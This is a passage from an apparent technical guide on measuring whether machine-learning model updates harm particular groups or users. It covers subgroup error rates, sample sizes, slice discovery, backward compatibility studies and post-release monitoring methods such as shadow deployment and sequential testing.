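The result can also depend on whether changes are measured as ratios or differences. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5% in one group and from 20% to 10% in the other. The rate halves in both groups, so a test on ratios shows no interaction, but a test on differences shows one because the falls are 5 and 10 percentage points. Differences are usually better for judging harm because they translate directly into numbers of failures.

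Auditors often check only whether the gap between two groups has grown. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows that this can mislead if the auditor ignores which group is ahead. In its example, the old model correctly identifies 50% of positive cases in both groups, and the new one identifies 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The gap has grown by 5 points, but audits with 500 positive cases from one group and 2,000 from the other would estimate the growth at only 3.05 points on average. The old model has no gap, but sampling error makes one appear, and the auditor subtracts its size from the new gap whichever group seems to be ahead. Averaging ten such audits doesn't remove the bias, because it runs in the same direction in all of them, but keeping the sign of the gap does.

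A gap can also shrink because the better-served group got worse, so the team should always publish each group's own rates.

### When the users change

In live use, the mix of users may change at the same time as the version. Suppose a system fails on 10% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's. If B's share of requests rises from 20% to 40%, the overall error rate rises from 12% to 14%, even though the system is the same. A change in users can also hide harm. In the example at the start of this section, suppose many of B's users give up after the update, and B's share falls from 20% to 10% as a result. The overall error rate is then 8.75%, which looks like an improvement on the original 10%, partly because users the system was failing have left.

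Reweighting removes this effect by applying each version's group rates to the same fixed population:

reweighted error rate = sum over groups of (fixed share of the group × error rate in the group)

With the original shares of 80% and 20%, the new version's rate is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%, the same as the old version's. Reweighting corrects the total, but the team still has to look at the separate rates to see that B is worse off.

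The choice of population can change whether an update appears to narrow or widen a gap between groups. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and original models that predicted employment from US Census records. When every record had equal weight, updating narrowed the gap in false positives between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the same predictions showed updating widening the gap by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people was higher with updating than without it under both weightings, by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with population weights.

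Reweighting also can't correct for changes within a group. If B's users start asking harder questions, B's error rate will rise regardless of the weights. The team can divide the groups further, for example by topic, but each division leaves fewer cases in each subgroup. Adjusting for one variable is often not enough. In experiments reported in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), comparing people with the same true outcome did not generally make a model's performance equal across groups.

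### How many cases a small group needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from one error rate to another at the 5% level, each version must handle this many cases from the group:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)))² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates and *p̄* is their average. For a rise from 10% to 20%, *n* is about 199. If the group makes up 2% of traffic, the team needs about 10,000 randomly drawn cases per version to get that many. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 cases from the group per version, or about 190,000 from general traffic.

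Testing more groups requires more cases from each one. With 20 groups and the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 20, the 199 cases become about 380. A team can reduce the number by running both versions on the same cases. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 20% because 12% of cases newly fail and 2% newly succeed, about 108 cases are enough. The easiest solution is to sample the small group deliberately instead of waiting for its cases to turn up, but this works only if the team knows who belongs to it before sampling.

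Small audits are usually inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of updated models, each with 1,250 observations in each of ten periods, and asked whether the gap between groups had changed by more than half a point. With a standard method, only 81 audits were conclusive, and 3 of those gave the wrong answer. With another common method on the same data, 419 were conclusive and 43 of those were wrong. A team that switches methods after an inconclusive result may just be accepting more errors.

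### Searching for groups that nobody named

The people an update harms may not belong to any group on the team's list. Slice discovery is an automated search for subsets of cases, called slices, on which a model does unusually badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes an early tool, Slice Finder, for data arranged in columns. It works as follows:

1. Form every slice that a single condition defines, such as "marital status = married".
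2. For each slice, calculate the effect size, which is √2 × (average loss inside the slice − average loss outside it) / √(variance inside + variance outside). The loss is a number that measures how wrong each prediction was.
3. Take the slices whose effect size exceeds a chosen threshold, test whether the difference is statistically significant, and report those that pass.
4. Add a second condition to the slices that did not qualify, such as "married and under 30", and repeat the steps. Then add a third.
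5. Stop after finding as many slices as the user asked for.

On census data about income, two of the slices it found were married people living with their spouse (14,065 people, effect size 0.58) and husbands (12,463 people, 0.52). These are largely the same people, so a long list of slices may contain only a few distinct problems. To look for harm from an update, the developer can replace the loss with a score of 1 for a negative flip, −1 for a positive flip and 0 for no change.

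Ten columns with five values each give 1,175 slices with one or two conditions, so testing every slice at the 5% level could produce about 59 false alarms. Slice Finder therefore uses a correction called alpha-investing. The search starts with a small allowance of permitted error, uses some on each test and regains some with each discovery. This correction suits Slice Finder because the tool tests larger and simpler slices first, where real problems are more likely. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a newer tool that can use ages or incomes without dividing them into bands and can work with relatively small datasets.

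Images and free text have no columns to search. *Domino* (2022) uses a model that places images and text in a shared mathematical space, and uses this to group similar failures and suggest a description of each group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested Domino and another algorithm by having people look at the slices and form hypotheses about which group the model was failing. According to the summary in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), models that did badly on a slice often did not do badly on the whole group it seemed to represent. For example, a slice might contain twenty misread photographs of people in headscarves, even though the model reads most other such photographs correctly. The description of a slice is therefore only a hypothesis, and the team should test it on new cases that fit it, including ones the model gets right.

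### Which groups lose when a model is compressed

Early work used small image classifiers and is now mainly of historical interest. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied pruning, which shrinks a network by removing its least important weights. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether accuracy in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. This is an interaction test that uses categories of objects instead of groups of people. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but 170 categories differed significantly from the general trend, compared with about 50 expected by chance at the 5% threshold. On average, the losses were larger than the gains.

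A follow-up looked at people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and then removed 95% of its weights. Overall accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. They emphasise that false positives, meaning people wrongly labelled blond, rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. They link this to the training data, in which blond women made up 14% of the photographs and blond men 0.85%. Converting all of their relative changes into rates gives a more complicated picture:

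| | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond but missed | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, but the error rate rose by more percentage points for women. Which group was harmed more depends on the type of error and on whether the comparison uses ratios or differences.

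Language models show similar changes. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 tests of social bias. In tests where the overall bias score had not changed significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. On one test, compressing the largest Qwen 2.5 model reduced biased answers about short people by 10.3% and increased those about men by 7%. The paper's largest changes, −14.1% and +18.6%, came from two different models, although its introduction presents them as a range within one model. Averaged over all models, the changes for the same two groups were −1.1% and +1.6%, so a developer can't use results from other models to predict which group will be the subject of more biased answers. These groups are the people described in the test questions, so the study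 doesn't show whether the models serve short or male users any differently.

### Medicine, speech and face recognition

The largest comparison in medicine used 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then followed two copies of each model to 2023, one left unchanged and one adjusted automatically whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates.

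Updating the models had no consistent effect on fairness. In all three original models, the accuracy gap between women and men grew over the decade. Updating brought the gap almost back to its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths, and made no difference for pneumonia. For pneumonia, updating improved accuracy for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

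Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less accurate for men, so the gap in accuracy between the sexes narrowed. Updating made the predictions more accurate for both sexes, but it helped men more and left a larger gap in later years. A hospital that looked only at the gap might have rejected the update. Men probably gained more because they accounted for ten times as many operations as women and the adjustments were meant to improve accuracy for all patients together.

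Even this dataset was too small for some groups. It contains 11,396 operations on Native American patients after 2013, or about 290 per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would be about three deaths per quarter, and Davis and colleagues compared only Black and white patients. Medical records may also be less reliable for some groups than for others. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model of opioid use that scored 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for white patients, where 1 is perfect, and considers how biased data, rather than better predictions, could produce such a result.

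*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it measured the gap in word error rate (the number of wrong words relative to the number spoken) between a standard accent and the accent with the most errors. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In the worst case, the error rate for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between a version of OpenAI's Whisper and the next system in the series, Meta's MMS.

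Meta built MMS mainly to cover more languages, not as an update of Whisper. The result shows what could happen to a customer who switched, but not that developers' own updates have the same effect. Choosing the accent with the highest average error also makes large swings more likely. Still, developers might well miss such a loss, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

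*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives a less pessimistic result. It tested nine speech models from three generations and found that the newest generation was no less fair than the one before, although eight of the nine models had a significant gap between Black and white speakers. The oldest model had the smallest relative gap, but only because it did badly for everyone, and its word error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%.

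A system can improve overall and still seriously harm one group, as face recognition in British policing shows. In 2021, the Home Office updated the algorithm that searches the Police National Database of custody photographs. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but more false positives for women than for men. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later independent test reports that, at the setting police use, the system returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. At a lower setting, the tests found false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The figure for Black people averages 0.4% for men and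 9.9% for women, so a test by ethnicity alone would have missed that Black women were the worst affected.

Changing a setting is also an update. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs raised the score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change the next month after police forces complained. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes settings at which the new algorithm combines high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The laboratory tested the two algorithms with similar but not identical methods and data, so the results are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

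### When group data are missing

Many developers don't know their users' ethnicity, age or disabilities, and collecting such data may be unlawful or may put people at risk. European data protection law, for example, allows organisations to process data on ethnicity or health only on limited grounds. This makes it hard to monitor live use by group, but it is less of a problem for testing before release. A developer can run both versions on recordings or photographs from volunteers who have agreed to give their details, as the speech studies did, or pay an independent laboratory to do it. Volunteers may differ from real users, so these tests can show that an update harms a group but not how many users it harms. Public bodies may also have legal reasons to test. In Britain, they must have due regard to equality when they carry out their functions.

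A 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues suggests a way to reduce the number of labels needed. The researchers compared the most common answer from 30 compressed networks with the most common answer from 30 uncompressed ones, which requires no information about the people in the photographs. With 90% of the weights removed, the two answers differed on 3,229 photographs, about 16% of the test set, and uncommon attributes were over-represented among them. Experts could label only the photographs where the answers differ. This shows who is over-represented among the changed cases, but to calculate a rate for each group, the team also needs to label a random sample of the rest. Complaints can't replace this labeling, since some groups complain more readily than others.

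### When the same people fail repeatedly

A group's error rate doesn't show how failures are spread among its members. Suppose the 2,000 cases from group B come from 400 people with five cases each. The 400 failures could be one for every person, which is a nuisance, or five for each of 80 people, for whom the system never works. An update could turn the first pattern into the second without changing B's error rate. If failures were independent, the chance that all five of a person's cases fail would be 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000, so even a few such people would suggest that the system consistently fails for some of its users.

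To detect this, the team needs a pseudonymous identifier for each person and should compare how many people had no failures, one failure, two failures and so on under each version. A person with the same number of failures under both versions may still be worse off if they had learned to work around the old failures. Repeated cases from the same people also increase the number of cases required, by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* for *m* cases per person with a correlation of *ρ* between them. With five cases per person and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 199 cases calculated earlier become about 600.

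Someone whom one product always fails can switch to another, unless the others fail them too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examines whether improvements reach people whom every available product fails. It uses the results of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems for each task. When one system improved, both competitors also failed on an average of 27% of the cases it had previously got wrong, but on only 10% of the cases it fixed.

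In one example from Toups and colleagues, Amazon's system for judging whether a review is positive or negative became about 2.5 points more accurate on one dataset. The update corrected 78 errors on reviews that both competitors also got wrong, but it introduced 78 new errors on other reviews that both competitors got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems failed on did not fall. These systems are now old, and the researchers counted reviews, photographs and recordings rather than following individuals. Some of this pattern is expected, because cases that all three systems get wrong are probably harder to fix. Toups and colleagues reply that the consequences for the person are the same whatever the cause.

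They also found that shared failures can affect some groups more than others. Across 656 photographs of skin lesions, two diagnostic models both failed on images of the darkest skin 8.2 points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on images of the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. Two dermatologists who judged the same photographs also tended to fail on the same ones, but this tendency did not vary significantly with skin tone.

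## Experiments on people and programs that depend on the old version

An update that moves failures to places where users have stopped checking can increase the harm even if it reduces the number of failures.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their shorter paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts whether patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose each version assesses 1,000 patients. The old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the doctor checks those predictions and catches every error. The new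 version makes 20, all on elderly patients, and the doctor catches none. The update reduces the system's errors by 60%, but the number that affect patients rises from 0 to 20.

If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the user catches a failure on case *i*, then:

expected uncaught failures = sum of (1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*) over the failing cases

An update changes the list of failing cases at once, while *q<sub>i</sub>* changes only as users learn from experience.

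### A game with an assistant that changes

Bansal and colleagues built an online game and hired players through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each player judged whether each box in a series was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Players could see a box's colour, shape and size but not its contents, and the correct answers were random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to judge the boxes unaided. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button always produced the right answer but earned nothing.

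Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors depended on two features of the box. For example, it might fail on blue squares. Accepting all its advice would earn nothing on average, because the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents). A player who knew exactly which boxes Marvin got wrong, and pressed "compute" only for those, would earn 3.2 cents per box.

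The game lasted 150 boxes. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- **Same error rule:** Marvin's errors still followed the same two features.
- **Compatible update:** The errors now depended on three features, but none were new. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares.
- **Incompatible update:** The errors also depended on three features, but some were on boxes that Marvin used to get right.

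Players did better after a compatible update. After an incompatible one, they did worse than with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their scores fell, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern. Both kinds of update made the error rule equally complicated, so complexity alone can't explain the difference.

This can happen because of the payoffs. Suppose a player ignores the update and keeps pressing "compute" only for blue squares. After a compatible update, the player still earns 3.2 cents per box. In the worst incompatible case, all the errors are on boxes the player accepts. Of every 100 boxes, the player accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per box. A player who learned the new rule perfectly would earn 3.4 cents per box. The update can therefore add at most 0.2 cents per box to a skilled player's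 earnings but can cut them by 3 cents. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the size of the loss depends on that penalty.

### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if it causes no new errors on cases where that user trusts the system. Developers seldom know what each user trusts, so the researchers also defined a score that covers every case:

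compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the two-by-two table, the score is *a*/(*a* + *b*). One minus the score is the share of the old version's successes that the update breaks. This is the negative flip rate computed over only the cases the old version got right.

A high score can be misleading. The score is 0 only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right, although Bansal and colleagues write that it is 0 if all the new version's errors are new. If two versions are each 90% accurate and have no failures in common, the score is 80/90, or 89%, the lowest possible for that accuracy. The score also weights new errors equally, whether they occur in areas that users always check or never check.

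The researchers then measured the compatibility score for models that predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using two types of model for each task. Every new version was better overall, but the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. An old version trained on only 200 examples probably got some cases right by luck, so more mature systems may well score higher.

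### What later studies found about users

People often fail to recognise a bad update even when they can watch both versions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, the system offered an updated agent. The researchers warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep.

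Some participants saw the two agents play the same board they had just given corrections on. When the update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, only 42.0% of this group's choices were correct, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Another group saw the board on which the two agents' scores differed most, and 72.7% of its choices were correct. But the groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether a demonstration helped would not have identified the better one.

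An update can also change users' opinions of a system without changing their behaviour. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) studied updates that changed the explanations a system gave for its advice. The new explanations did not affect how readily people took the advice, but they could affect their trust in the system and satisfaction with it. Developers who want to know whether an update has changed reliance should therefore record what users do as well as what they say.

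It is less clear whether people respond to where failures occur or only to how many there are. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 577 people an AI tool that made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew, then having them bid to use it. The average bid fell from 27 cents at the 10% error rate to 24 cents at 30% and 21 cents at 50%. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. This suggests that people might not adjust much if an update moved failures from hard tasks to easy ones. However, a bid reflects a person's opinion of the whole tool, and someone who bids the same amount may still check its easy diagrams more carefully. The experiment also did not test an update, since the tool never changed.

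Few researchers have studied updates in real use. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) combines an online experiment with a diary study of people using face recognition to identify the subjects of historical photographs. Changing the underlying model affected how well people and the system performed together and what users did next. Users developed their own theories about how the system worked.

### How quickly people relearn

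The harm from outdated expectations lasts until users learn the new pattern of failures, and there is little evidence on how long that takes. Marvin's players had 75 boxes in which to adjust, but they learned after every box whether they had been right, and the new rule involved only three features. The doctor in the earlier example might wait a month to find out whether a patient returned. If the new version is wrong about 5% of elderly patients, the doctor will encounter one such error per 20 elderly patients on average.

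*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence that people can adapt quickly when they see results immediately. In the experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts, using either OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the picture, but running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the newer model, which they worked out by trial and error in under half an hour. But each person used only one model, so nobody had to unlearn habits formed on the older one.

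Telling users where a system fails may shorten the learning period. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read descriptions of a model's typical failures learned more quickly when to overrule it in two of the tasks, one involving reviews and the other birds. The researchers suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, but they did not test this. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that general notes about an update add to users' workload and may not help them decide whether to believe a particular answer.

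None of these experiments followed professionals through an update in their own work, where mistakes have real consequences and habits may be years old. The game with Marvin shows that a more accurate system can make its users perform worse, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory or how long it lasts.

### Programs tuned to a model's errors

Programs that depend on a model's old behaviour stay the same after an update unless someone changes them. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that uses a text recognition model to read receipts. To catch fraud, it keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle" with zeros or "Nlke" with an L. The list works only if the model can distinguish a zero from the letter O. More fake receipts will pass if an update makes the model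 worse at distinguishing such characters, even if it reads text better overall.

Srivastava and colleagues simulated such an update by training the old model on a small, clean set of characters and the new one on a set five times as large. In the larger set, they swapped a quarter of the labels between "0" and "o" and between "i" and "l", as hurried labellers might. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 77%. The compatibility score was 89%, but 29% of the new model's errors were on characters that the old model had classified correctly.

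The researchers did not run a real fraud detector. They multiplied the accuracies for the characters in each name to estimate how often the model would read the whole name correctly, which the list requires. Converted into the share of fake names caught, their estimates are:

| Fake name | Caught with old model | Caught with new model |
|---|---|---|
| Nlke | 45% | 13.6% |
| G00gle | 14.7% | 1.0% |
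| ZUP (for 7UP) | 51% | 15.4% |

The old model was poor at this task, so a real department would probably have started with a better one. Even so, an update that raised average accuracy by 13 points would have made the list nearly useless.

"ZUP" is on the list even though the researchers never changed the labels for Z. Accuracy on that letter still fell from 79% to 21%. In most experiments, the new errors were concentrated where the training labels were wrong, but they could also spread to neighbouring categories. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers left 0 out of the task but added images of it to the training data, labelled as 6. The new model then made more new errors on 2, 5 and 9 as well as 6.

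Checking accuracy by category can miss the damage if the affected group isn't one of the categories. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues updated a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The new training data included wrong labels for many reviews that mentioned comedy. When between 40% and 47% of those labels were wrong, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the newly broken cases, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. The test had only 400 reviews, so these percentages are rough. Reading the broken cases would have revealed the problem with comedies even if nobody had thought to check accuracy by genre.

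### Replacing a search component

Many language model systems search a collection of documents, and the model writes an answer from the results. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) studied what happens when a developer replaces the search component. The old component, BM25, is a long-established method that matches keywords. The three replacements, BGE, E5 and SPLADE, use neural networks to match questions with passages. Irankhah and Arif tested them on general knowledge questions (Natural Questions), questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA) and financial questions (FiQA). A search succeeded if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 results.

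This gave 45 combinations of replacement, question set and number of results. In all 45, the replacement succeeded on more questions than BM25 did but failed on some where BM25 had succeeded. The five result limits use the same rankings, so the 45 combinations are not independent and amount to nine comparisons.

The replacements lost the most when only the top result counted, failing on 8.6% to 37.5% of the searches where BM25 had succeeded. In the worst case, BGE raised the number of successful searches on Natural Questions from 517 to 1,225 but lost 194 of the original 517. When the top ten results counted, the replacements lost 1.9% to 12.4% of BM25's successes. A minor update to BM25, adjusting one of its settings, lost 20 to 23 of its 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, while the replacements lost 63 to 97.

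The measured loss also depends on how success is defined. With ten results on HotpotQA, the replacements lost about 2% of BM25's successes. When Irankhah and Arif required every relevant passage to appear, which a question that combines facts may need, the loss was 12.3% to 17.3%. In all the tests, some losses may not be real, because a replacement may have found a useful passage that nobody had labelled as relevant.

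A broken search doesn't always lead to a worse answer. Irankhah and Arif tested a small language model with each set of search results for the 424 broken HotpotQA searches across the three replacements. In 76 cases (18%), the model answered correctly with BM25's results and wrongly with the replacement's. In a comparison group where both searches had succeeded, this happened in 5% of cases. Most of the broken searches made no difference because the model had already answered wrongly with BM25's results. Of the 79 questions it had answered correctly, it got 76 wrong with the replacement's results. A stronger model would probably have answered more questions correctly with BM25's results, so more answers could have become wrong, though it might also have answered some of them correctly without searching.

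### Whether compatibility slows improvement

Hatherley argues that systems need updates because the world changes, and that the more a developer insists on keeping old behaviour for compatibility, the less each update can improve the system. Compatibility is also hard to measure where experts disagree about the right answer, as they do in diagnosing sepsis.

A stronger version of the objection is that compatibility preserves old mistakes. This is not true of the compatibility score, which counts only the old version's correct answers. It is true of some training methods. Bansal and colleagues tried one that pushes the new model to imitate all the old one's outputs, and they note that this also encourages it to copy the old model's errors. Their main method instead adds an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right:

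total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses *λ*, the weight given to compatibility. Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview* describes an open-source library for comparing the results of different weights. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. Srivastava and colleagues found that the penalty could even improve accuracy when the new training data contained wrong labels, presumably because the old model's correct answers helped offset the wrong labels.

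The search experiments give a more exact estimate of how much is lost. Irankhah and Arif took results alternately from BM25 and its replacement, BGE, keeping the total at ten. The table compares this mixture with BGE alone, using figures calculated from their results.

| Question set | Broken searches avoided | Repaired searches given up | Repairs given up per break avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 103 | 38 | 0.4 |
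| FiQA | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Natural Questions | 49 | 202 | 4.1 |

On HotpotQA, the mixture was both better overall and more compatible. On Natural Questions, it is worth using only if a newly broken search does at least four times as much harm as a repaired one does good. That ratio might be reasonable for a fraud team with rules built around the old results, but not for a casual user. Keeping all ten results from each component would avoid every broken search and keep every repair, but the language model would have to process up to twice as much text.

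The game with Marvin suggests that how long the new version stays in use also matters. In the worst case calculated earlier, a player loses 3 cents per box before learning the new rule and gains 0.2 cents per box afterwards. The player therefore needs 15 boxes after learning the rule to make up for each box played before. If the developer updates the system again before users recover their losses, they may never benefit from its higher accuracy.

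These results support partial compatibility more than strict compatibility. A developer can preserve correct behavior in the cases that people and programs rely on most and accept some new errors elsewhere. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) goes further and adjusts the penalty to each user. Srivastava and colleagues accept that more accuracy may be worth some incompatibility when the stakes are low or the broken cases seldom arise. Strict compatibility also reduces fairness, because it protects people the old version served well by preventing improvements that would have helped those it failed.

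## Monitoring systems in use after an update

Some failures appear only after release, because users ask for things the test set didn't cover or because their requests run on different computers from the developer's tests. Finding them requires comparing the old and new versions on live requests, which is harder than comparing them on a fixed set of cases.

### Three ways to compare versions on live requests

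In silent running, also called shadow deployment, each live request goes to both versions, but users see only the old version's answer. If the team grades both answers, it can fill in the two-by-two table for real requests, and differences between users or between weeks can't explain the result. But the team learns nothing about how people react to the new version. In a conversation, every user message after the first responds to the old version, so the new one has to continue a discussion it might never have had. Silent running is also unsuitable for agents that take real actions, unless the new agent works in a simulated copy of the system. Otherwise both versions would act, and every refund, for example, would be issued twice.

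In a random release, often called an A/B test, a random share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The two groups are alike on average and use the system over the same period, so a news event or the start of a school term affects both. The comparison also includes users' reactions to the new version. But each request goes to only one version, so the team can compare failure rates but can't count negative flips. The team should assign versions by person rather than by request, because someone who gets a different version with every message can't learn where either one fails. It should also keep counting people who stop using the system, since they may have left because of the update.

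Developers often release an update to 1% of users first and increase the share in stages. This is a random release only if they choose the early users at random, since volunteers or employees may behave differently from other users. Early stages also provide little data on small groups. If a system receives a million requests a day, a 1% release covers about 10,000 of them, and a group that makes up 2% of traffic contributes about 200. If that group's failure rate was 10% before the update, it would have to rise to about 16% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in those 200 requests.

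If all users switch to the new version at once, the team can only compare the period before the update with the period after it, and anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. Reweighting corrects for a change in the mix of users, but only for recorded traits. The comparison is much stronger if the team keeps a small random group on the old version for a few weeks, or if it has a similar product that it didn't update. If failures rose by three percentage points in the updated product and two in the other, the update probably accounts for about one of the three points.

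| Design | Same requests | Same period | Comparable users | Users react to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random release | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Before and after | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

### Missing and delayed outcomes

Live requests don't come with the right answers. A crash is obvious, but many failures are found only if someone checks, and people tend to check the answers that look suspicious. For example, a hospital biopsies moles that an AI system flags but not those it clears. If an update makes the system clear more moles, the hospital will see fewer false alarms, but any additional missed cancers may go unrecorded for months.

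The usual remedy is to check a random sample of the outputs that drew no complaints. Suppose users complain about 500 of 10,000 outputs, and 200 of the complaints are justified. Staff then check one in twenty of the other 9,500 and find 19 failures, which suggests about 380 among all 9,500. The estimated total is 580 failures, or 5.8%, and nearly two thirds of them led to no complaint. Because the sample is small, the figure of 380 could be off by about 170 in either direction.

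Delays in discovering failures can create a false shift in composition. Suppose both versions of a legal assistant cause 100 crashes and 100 pieces of bad advice each week, and bad advice takes four weeks to discover. A week after the update, the new version's record contains 100 crashes and no bad advice, so all its failures seem to be crashes. The team should compare the versions after the same length of follow-up. For example, it could count only failures discovered within 30 days of each request, and leave out the newest requests until 30 days have passed.

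### Why checking every day causes false alarms

A team that monitors a release will want to look at the results every day. A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team looks once, but each further look raises that chance. If nothing has changed and the team each day tests all the data collected so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five days, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. It keeps rising towards 100% as the team keeps testing.

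The statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test. After each result, the team updates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the results so far if the failure rate has risen / probability of the same results if it has not

The team raises an alarm if the ratio reaches an upper boundary, concludes that there was no rise if it falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise keeps collecting data. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and *β* the acceptable chance of missing a real rise, the boundaries are:

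upper boundary = (1 − *β*) / *α*

lower boundary = *β* / (1 − *α*)

Let *A* be the upper boundary. Every sequence of results that ends there is at least *A* times as probable if the rate has risen as if it has not. If the rate has risen, the test should end at *A* with probability 1 − *β*, so if it has not, the test ends there with probability at most (1 − *β*)/*A*. Setting this bound equal to *α* gives *A* = (1 − *β*)/*α*. The same argument gives the lower boundary. With *α* and *β* both at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.05.

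### Monitoring one failure type while the total stays flat

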